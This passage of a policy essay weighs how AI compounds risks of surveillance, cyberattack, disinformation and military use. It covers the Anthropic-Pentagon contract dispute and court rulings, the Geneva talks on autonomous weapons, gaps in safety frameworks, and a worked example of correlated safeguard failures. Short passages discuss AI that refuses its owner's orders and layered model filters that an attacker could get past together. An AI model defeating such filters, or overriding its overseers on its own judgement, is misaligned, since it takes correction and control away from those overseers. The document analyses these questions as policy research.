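Dissidents who write anonymously have a similar problem, with the state as the attacker. If each post carries an independent 2% chance of revealing who wrote it, someone who writes 100 posts has an 87% chance of being identified.

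Inside a computer network, an attacker often has to succeed at every step. Suppose an intruder must get past ten defences and has a 50% chance of passing each one undetected. On average, one attempt in 1,024 will succeed. AI makes it easy to try many times, and 1,000 independent attempts would give the attacker a 62% chance of at least one success. But the defender could offset a tenfold increase in attempts by adding three or four more such defences.

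An attacker's speed is harder to offset. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the risk of a breach depends heavily on how quickly defenders detect an intruder relative to how quickly the intruder gets past each defence. If faster AI raised the chance of passing each of ten defences from 50% to 80%, about one attempt in nine would succeed, and the defender would need 31 defences to restore the original odds. Defenders can also slow an intruder by limiting data transfers, for instance, or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

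In *Deception and Detection*, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that AI will help cyberdefence more than offence, because attackers need creative deception, which AI models struggle with, while defenders need to recognise patterns, which models do very well. AISI's December test, in which two OpenAI models took over a hardened network, gives some reason to doubt the claim about attackers but does not refute it, because the network had no security staff to deceive. A better test would put equally capable AI on both sides.

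*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side has the advantage, because the goal is to help defenders either way. That makes sense for people who build defences, but anyone estimating the net risk still needs at least a rough answer.

#### Drones against drones

Drones can stop other drones, but larger numbers may favour the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe first consider missiles fired at a warship. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and 90% of the interceptors hit, on average one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and ten get through in an attack of 100, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors. The ship cannot keep adding interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

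Defensive drones might do better. They can hover around a target, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might leave no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that very large numbers of drones would eventually favour the defender.

Better defences do not always make states better off. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) modelled two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states did best when defence had a large advantage, because a few weapons were enough to keep the peace. When offence had a large advantage, war was likely but tended to be short and less costly. The states did worst in between, where deterring an attack took heavy spending on arms. If AGI first gave attackers a large advantage, defences that removed only part of it could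 leave both states worse off.

#### Checking claims

AI can also check what propagandists say. The automated checker in Hackenburg and colleagues' study rated far more claims than a team of professionals could have. But a correction has to reach the people who heard the false claim, and it competes with everything else for their attention. Fact-checking also does little against fake accounts that mostly express opinions. The best defence there may be to look for connections between accounts, since one carelessly run account could expose hundreds of others.

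#### Defenders who cannot invest

Most of these comparisons assume that the defender can keep up with the attacker, but, as Amodei argues, citizens would not have AI to match their government's. Suppose a government's AI finds 90 of the 100 flaws in a phone, but the manufacturer finds and fixes only 50. The government can then expect 45 ways into the phone. AGI could therefore favour defence in wars between states and still leave citizens with little protection from their own government. Citizens depend more on limits that the government accepts or others can enforce.

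### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to use contracts to limit how the US military used AI. In the summer of 2024, the Pentagon agreed to use Claude for classified work under several restrictions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan, described two of them on the podcast EconTalk (2026). One barred the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance, and the other barred its use in weapons that identify, track and kill people without human intervention. The Trump administration kept both restrictions when it expanded the arrangement in July 2025, in a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

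The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than ordinary customers, including permission to use Claude for offensive cyber operations. Its two prohibitions were only written promises. The company could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

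In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but not these two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that Ball says the government typically reserves for companies from hostile countries. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat, which implied that Claude was essential, was hard to reconcile with treating it as a danger to national security.

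Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. In early March, the Pentagon issued a formal designation and gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The war with Iran had begun by then, and Claude was reportedly still in use.

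#### The case for each side

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without human involvement. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not kept up with AI. Ball points out that under much of national security law, using data that agencies buy, such as phone locations, does not count as surveillance. An agency with enough AI could therefore track millions of people legally, so a promise to act lawfully would not prevent the surveillance Anthropic feared.

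Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell says in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the department has "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he calls illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. But if the law defines surveillance narrowly, the Pentagon could keep that promise and still do much of what Anthropic meant by surveillance.

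The government mainly argued that elected officials, not an AI company, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses the head of an AI company. Trump wrote that decisions about how to fight belong to the commander-in-chief. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool the armed forces depend on.

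Officials also feared that Claude might stop working during an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a Pentagon memorandum about an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

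The argument about democratic authority is a good reason not to let a supplier direct military operations, but a weaker reason to punish the supplier, because the Pentagon could have bought a different model and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic's position is also weak in one respect, because a company that can impose limits most people would welcome can also impose limits that serve its own interests. Amodei lists AI companies among the actors to worry about.

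#### Two courts

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one of the designations. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

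On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the second law, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly. The majority held that the definition covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its use, even with "noble intentions". Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on old versions forever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

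Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that honestly enforces its published terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic warned that the ruling exposes other American firms to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon, as Law360 reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases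 since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands in the meantime.

#### What rivals accepted

OpenAI agreed in principle to supply its models for classified work soon after Anthropic refused. In Ball's account, the agreement lacks Anthropic's two prohibitions and relies on technical safeguards instead. For example, a model could detect a request for domestic mass surveillance and refuse it.

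A model that refuses orders could be a stronger safeguard than a promise in a contract, because it would work even if the supplier never learned of the request. But an agency could divide a surveillance programme into thousands of requests that each looked ordinary. Such a model also seems closer than Anthropic's contract to what the Pentagon said it feared.

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised the same concerns. If that is right, one company's refusal can delay a government but not stop it, much as one soldier's refusal does not stop a massacre. But only a few companies make the most capable models, so a joint refusal by them would need far fewer people than one by an army. The appeals court's ruling makes a joint refusal riskier for the companies.

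### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

A treaty would not depend on suppliers' consciences. Governments discussed one for autonomous weapons at a five-day conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

The legal news site Jurist reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for one, counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it. The main proposal would have started treaty negotiations, to finish by 2028.

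The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia argued that the laws of war already covered autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty replied that governments had written those laws before machines could choose targets.

The argument on the final night was largely about wording. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the treaty's supporters weakened their text step by step to win over the two objectors. At about 2 a.m. on the Saturday, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. By 3.30 a.m., the text contained neither.

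The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who favours such rules, thinks states that want them will have to pursue them outside this process.

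The Swiss view is defensible, since the experts now have a deadline and a text to produce. But the agreement does not limit any weapon, and either objector can veto a binding result in 2028. The technology will probably have changed a great deal by then.

Even a binding treaty would be hard to enforce, because an inspector who examined a drone's hardware might not be able to tell whether a person or the software had picked its targets. Rules based on the laws of war would offer demonstrators little protection, because those laws apply to armed conflict, not ordinary policing.

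### When one remedy feeds another threat

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a much more drastic form of protection in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Anyone could then destroy a city, a tiny number of people would want to, and the police would have to stop all of them. If one person in 10 million tried, that would be 800 people in a population of 8 billion, and police who caught 99% of them would still miss eight.

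Bostrom suggests that a civilisation might survive such an invention only through extremely effective preventive policing and stronger global governance. In one version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs of an attack. He does not recommend building this now, and he recognises that it could help a tyrant. His argument applies only if a technology gives individuals such power, and engineered pathogens are probably the closest real candidate.

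A system that could find 800 would-be mass murderers could also find 800 strike organisers. A new government could use the same cameras, data centres and trained officials, and would only have to change what the software looked for. In a society without the system, a would-be tyrant would have to build it first. Good intentions at the start would be little protection. In a scenario from the Center on Long-Term Risk, democracies never end their emergency surveillance.

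Other remedies create similar conflicts.

| Remedy | Threat it reduces | Threat it could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of everyone | Mass killing by individuals | Lasting tyranny |
| Identity checks for online accounts | Fake crowds | Exposure of anonymous critics |
| Access to the best models only for a few companies and agencies | Crime and terrorism | A coup by people with exclusive access |
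| Open release of capable models | Concentration of power | Hacking and surveillance by small autocracies |
| AI that always obeys its owner | Loss of control | Abuse by the owner |
| Company limits on government use | Abuse by the government | Unelected power over the government |

Some of these conflicts are easier to reduce than others. To expose a fake crowd, a platform needs to know whether each account belongs to a different person, but not who that person is. An independent body could check that the accounts belong to different people and keep the names from both the platform and the police. The protection would last only as long as the body could resist government demands for its records.

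If only a government and its suppliers can use the most capable models, nobody outside has AI good enough to check what they are doing. Giving courts, legislators and independent auditors the same models would help, without making them available to every criminal, but it would also create more places where someone could steal them.

The conflict over when an AI should obey may be the hardest to resolve. An AI that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide. But someone has to decide which orders it refuses, and an AI that can refuse its owner may do so when the owner is right. Training it to obey a court as well as a president would divide control over it, but only if the president could not retrain it.

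Defences placed where an attack would do its damage usually involve less of a conflict. Repairing a hospital's software protects its patients from criminals without giving anyone new power over the public. Similar repairs to phones make them harder for the secret police to break into. A government that wants to keep reading those phones could order the manufacturer to leave a flaw in place, but criminals might find it too.

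## How compounding changes a risk assessment

Someone assessing disinformation might recommend identity checks for online accounts, while someone assessing surveillance might oppose them. Assessing the harms together, as recommended in claim C, can change both the estimated size of the risk and the best response to it.

### How current assessments divide the subject

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), discusses risks in eight sections, including sections on influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. No section is about surveillance or how armies use AI. The report has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, which also covered privacy, because it concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves wider concerns to other bodies, including a scientific panel at the United Nations.

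That panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. According to UN News (2026), the report groups security with systems and the environment, and puts human rights, information and democracy in another group, so a drone attack and the propaganda used to excuse it would probably appear in different parts of the report.

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) exclude military AI, although they call it an important part of the subject. They sort the remaining risks into five areas, one of which covers false and misleading information. They warn that the areas are not independent, because a single incident often involves several.

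*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest list, a database of 1,725 entries compiled from 74 earlier frameworks. One category covers disinformation, surveillance and influence on a large scale, and another covers cyberattacks and weapons, including autonomous ones. Concentration of power comes under economic and social harm. The database therefore includes all three harms in claim C, but it does not estimate how likely they are to occur together. Only 7% of the frameworks include risks from several AI systems interacting.

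The European Union has turned some of these categories into duties. Its AI Act places extra obligations on companies with the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives the companies a way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, they must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
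- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

Companies must also look for other large-scale risks. The code's examples include the concentration of power and threats to privacy and democratic processes, so a company could examine surveillance as one of these risks, but neither list includes military use.

The code comes closest to requiring a joint assessment. Companies have to consider whether one risk could trigger others, and then decide whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. But each company chooses its own way of judging this, and its estimates can be purely qualitative. A company that rates manipulation "moderate" and cyberattacks "critical" has no obvious way to work out the chance of both happening together.

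#### Persuasion in the developers' frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In 2024, METR, which evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These frameworks covered threats including biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that copy themselves or automate AI research.

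Companies have been less consistent about persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it in April 2025 and kept three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

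Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for models with powerful manipulative abilities. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still lists manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers influence operations and election interference. The company wrote it to comply with European and Californian rules. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of its other three categories of risk, but it is still developing a way to assess manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". Google DeepMind (2026) also calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory". OpenAI's list of risks could change again, because the company was rewriting its main framework in August after a model came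 close to a critical level of cyber ability, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing before release. The evidence on disinformation partly supports this, because a campaign's effect depends heavily on how many people it reaches, which a test of the model cannot measure. But if one team assesses hacking and another handles propaganda, both may overlook the possibility that stolen emails could be used in a smear campaign.

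A company's definition of severe harm can also miss harm that surveillance does over time. OpenAI's definition includes the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A police force that used AI to jail 20 critics a week might never come near either figure in one incident, but it would jail more than 10,000 people in ten years.

The table compares these assessments. "Military use" means use by armies, not the help a model might give to a terrorist.

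| Assessment | Surveillance | Military use | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report by Bengio and colleagues | No section | No section | Its own section |
| Report by Qiao and colleagues | No area of its own | Excluded | Part of information integrity |
| Database by Slattery and colleagues | Listed with disinformation | Autonomous weapons listed | Listed with surveillance |
| Code from the European Commission | Only through examples such as privacy | Not listed | One of four main risks |
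| Second framework from OpenAI | Not listed | Not listed | Listed, but the method is exploratory |
| Framework from Google DeepMind | Not listed | Not listed | Listed, but the threshold is exploratory |

Some of the gaps are reasonable. A developer can test whether a model writes malicious code, but it can't test what an interior ministry will do with the model two years later. A company may also address surveillance in its contracts, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon. Specialists usually understand their own subject better than a general committee would, but problems arise if nobody combines their results or someone combines them incorrectly.

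### Three correct estimates and one wrong answer

The following example is invented. Suppose three safeguards stand between a ruler and a lasting tyranny: journalists expose abuses, the security forces refuse to commit them, and dissidents avoid being found. Three specialists each study one safeguard. They allow properly for AGI, and each correctly concludes that the safeguard has a 10% chance of failing over the next decade. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three safeguards fail is:

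0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is one in 1,000. But the failures might have a common cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one actor gains control of AGI and uses it to find journalists' sources, replace soldiers with machines and identify anonymous critics. In that case, each safeguard fails with probability 0.8. The specialists' overall figure of 10% is still right, so each safeguard must fail less often in the other 95% of cases:

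(0.1 − 0.05 × 0.8) / 0.95 ≈ 0.063

If the failures are independent within each of the two cases, the chance that all three safeguards fail is now:

0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.063³ ≈ 0.026

This is about one in 39, or some 26 times the first answer. The specialists' estimates were correct, but multiplying them to get the first answer wrongly assumed that the failures were independent.

The three separate estimates show only that the joint risk is between zero, if the three failures never happen together, and 10%, if they always do. The next table shows how the joint risk changes with the common cause while each safeguard's overall failure rate stays at 10%.

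| Chance that one actor controls AGI | Each safeguard's failure rate in that case | Chance that all three fail | Compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common cause | – | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.6% | 6 times |
| 5% | 50% | 0.7% | 7 times |
| 5% | 80% | 2.6% | 26 times |

A common cause also changes which defences are worth having. In the 26-fold case, about 99% of the joint failures happen when one actor controls AGI. Suppose the country adds the courts as a fourth safeguard, and they fail as often as each of the other three, both when one actor controls AGI and when none does. If all the failures were independent, adding the courts would cut the joint risk to a tenth. With the common cause, it cuts the risk by only about a fifth. But if the courts failed only 10% of the time even when one actor controlled AGI, adding them would still cut the risk to a tenth.

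The same reasoning applies to the technical safeguards on a model. Bengio and colleagues recommend layering several of them because each has weaknesses. But four filters that rely on the same underlying model may share a flaw, so an attacker who gets past one could get past all four.

Separate assessments are sometimes good enough. The expected number of safeguard failures is 0.3, with or without the common cause. If each failure causes a loss of 10 units and coinciding failures do no extra harm, the expected loss is 3 units either way. But if losing all three safeguards also allows a dictatorship that adds a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 4 units when the failures are independent and about 29 units when they have the common cause.

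Claim C is therefore strongest where several failures together do far more damage than they would separately, as in a permanent tyranny. But connections between safeguards can also lower the risk. For example, a crackdown on newspapers might warn dissidents to be more careful, making them harder to find just when the press had failed.

### Mistakes that joint assessments invite

Because the categories overlap, adding up their risks can count the same danger twice and overstate the total. Slattery and colleagues found that many frameworks put covering every risk ahead of keeping the categories separate. They also point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, which are very different risks. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, accept overlapping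 categories in their own catalogue, which engineers can use as a checklist, where listing a danger twice does no harm.

Suppose officials spread a false story about a trade union, use phone records to find its members, and jail 100 of them. Specialists in disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power could each count 100 prisoners, and a joint report that added their counts would wrongly give 300. Gipiškis and colleagues distinguish a harm, which is the damage or loss, from a risk source, which can give rise to it. The story and the phone records are both risk sources for the same harm, the jailing of 100 people.

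An assessor can also count AGI's effect twice. In the worked example, the specialists' 10% already includes the chance that one actor controls AGI. If an assessor treated 10% as the failure rate in normal conditions and then added the 5% scenario, each safeguard's overall failure rate would rise to 13.5%, about a third too high. The chance of losing all three safeguards would hardly change.

If the chance that one actor controls AGI is between 0.1% and 10%, the joint risk is 1.5 to 51 times the figure for independent failures. Nobody has good enough evidence to choose a number in that range with confidence, so any single estimate would be partly a guess. Even Google DeepMind, which can test its own models, says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. It is better to publish the range and check whether the decision changes within it. Independent inspection of military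 AI might be justified even near the bottom of the range, but a ban on some technology only near the top.

Vivid scenarios can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. For example, a terrorist attack might lead to emergency powers, which the government uses to create a drone corps that then surrounds parliament. This story is easier to picture than "the government misuses its army", but it can't be more likely, because it is only one of the ways a government could misuse an army. If a story has six steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the previous ones do, the whole story has only about a 12% chance of coming true.

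People can also be too quick to dismiss a danger because one scenario for it is unlikely. If ten scenarios each had a 2% chance and no two could happen together, there would be a 20% chance that one of them happened. Companies that follow the EU code have to write scenarios for each main risk, so they could make either mistake. One check is to remove a scenario's details one at a time and see whether the conclusion still holds.

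An assessment that leaves out benefits tends to favour too many restrictions. Bengio and colleagues focus on risks but note that AI is already useful in healthcare, science and education. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate use the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They think restrictions on what AI can do are justified when the potential harm is high, other measures are not enough, and there is a targeted way to restrict the dangerous ability.

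AI can also strengthen the safeguards. It might help a newspaper check leaked documents or help a dissident secure a phone. Suppose such tools halve each safeguard's failure rate in the worked example, but only when no single actor controls AGI. Each safeguard's overall failure rate falls from 10% to 7%, which could prevent a great deal of suffering. The chance of losing all three stays at about 2.6%, because nearly all joint failures happen when one actor does control AGI, and the tools don't help then. An assessment that reported only one of these results would mislead decision-makers.

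### A procedure for joint assessment

The six steps below are one way to avoid these mistakes. The example is a legislature deciding whether the interior ministry may use an AGI to read police files and plan operations.

1. **State the baseline without AGI.** The ministry may already use narrow AI to recognise faces and number plates. The legislature should estimate how many people the police would wrongly arrest with those tools, so that it doesn't blame AGI for arrests that would have happened anyway.

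2. **Name the bottleneck.** Anderljung and Hazell trace each misuse through a "Misuse Chain". Someone acquires the abilities needed, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. The abilities often include things AI can't supply. Someone who designs a poison with AI still needs the ingredients, and an influence campaign on social media needs accounts that look authentic. The ministry might have plenty of cameras but too few detectives to read the files.

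3. **Ask what generality removes.** An AGI could relieve a shortage of detectives but not a shortage of prison cells. If the cells are already full, faster detective work may change who goes to prison more than how many people do. The legislature should also check whether a cheaper narrow system could remove the same bottleneck, because refusing permission for the AGI would then achieve little.

4. **List shared causes.** For each pair of safeguards, the legislature can ask what single event would disable both. Newspapers and dissidents might rely on the same messaging service, for example, and an emergency law might suspend both the courts and the right to protest. Google DeepMind treats a model's ability to do AI research in a similar way, as something that could increase several other risks at once. Each shared cause should appear once, with a note of every safeguard it affects.

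5. **Estimate conditional probabilities.** A conditional probability is the chance of one event if another has happened. The legislature could ask how likely the police are to obey an unlawful order if the press has already failed to expose the plan. In the worked example, the chance that the first safeguard fails is 10%. If it fails, the chance that the second fails is about 36%, and if both fail, the chance for the third is about 72%. Multiplying these three figures gives the correct 2.6%.

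6. **Record what would change the estimates.** The European Commission's code already asks companies to describe foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold. The legislature could do the same. It might raise its estimate if the ministry bought armed drones without independent inspection, and lower it if judges got their own technical staff. It should also name someone to check for such changes and reopen the decision.

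Assessors need to choose the baseline with particular care when several companies are involved. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already available. If they are, its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but if five companies apply it in turn, each can correctly report a small addition while the total risk keeps growing. A public assessor should therefore measure all five against the same baseline.

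Experiments can help with the third step. Google DeepMind (2026) tests manipulation by randomly assigning people to a group that uses no AI or to one of two groups in which a model tries to influence them. The researchers explicitly tell the model to do so in only one of those two groups. They measure what people do as well as what they believe. A similar test for the ministry could give solved cases to detectives with their existing software and to an AGI working alone, then compare their speed and how often each accused the wrong person.

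The fifth step is likely to be the hardest because it needs records of how safeguards have failed together, and such records are scarce. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Companies that signed the EU code were still discussing how to forecast dangerous abilities and identify manipulation scenarios in 2026, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. One option they considered was combining different companies' forecasts, which could improve the estimate of when a dangerous ability will arrive but would not show which safeguards are likely to fail together.

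Even with a good estimate, the legislature must still decide whether a 2.6% chance of losing all three safeguards is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most difficult step in safety engineering, because it combines moral and technical judgement. They argue that engineers and their managers should not make the moral judgement alone. The legislature would also depend on others for most of the facts. The developer knows what the model can do, journalists know how well they can protect their sources, and the ministry, which has the strongest reason to withhold information, knows how it plans to use the model.
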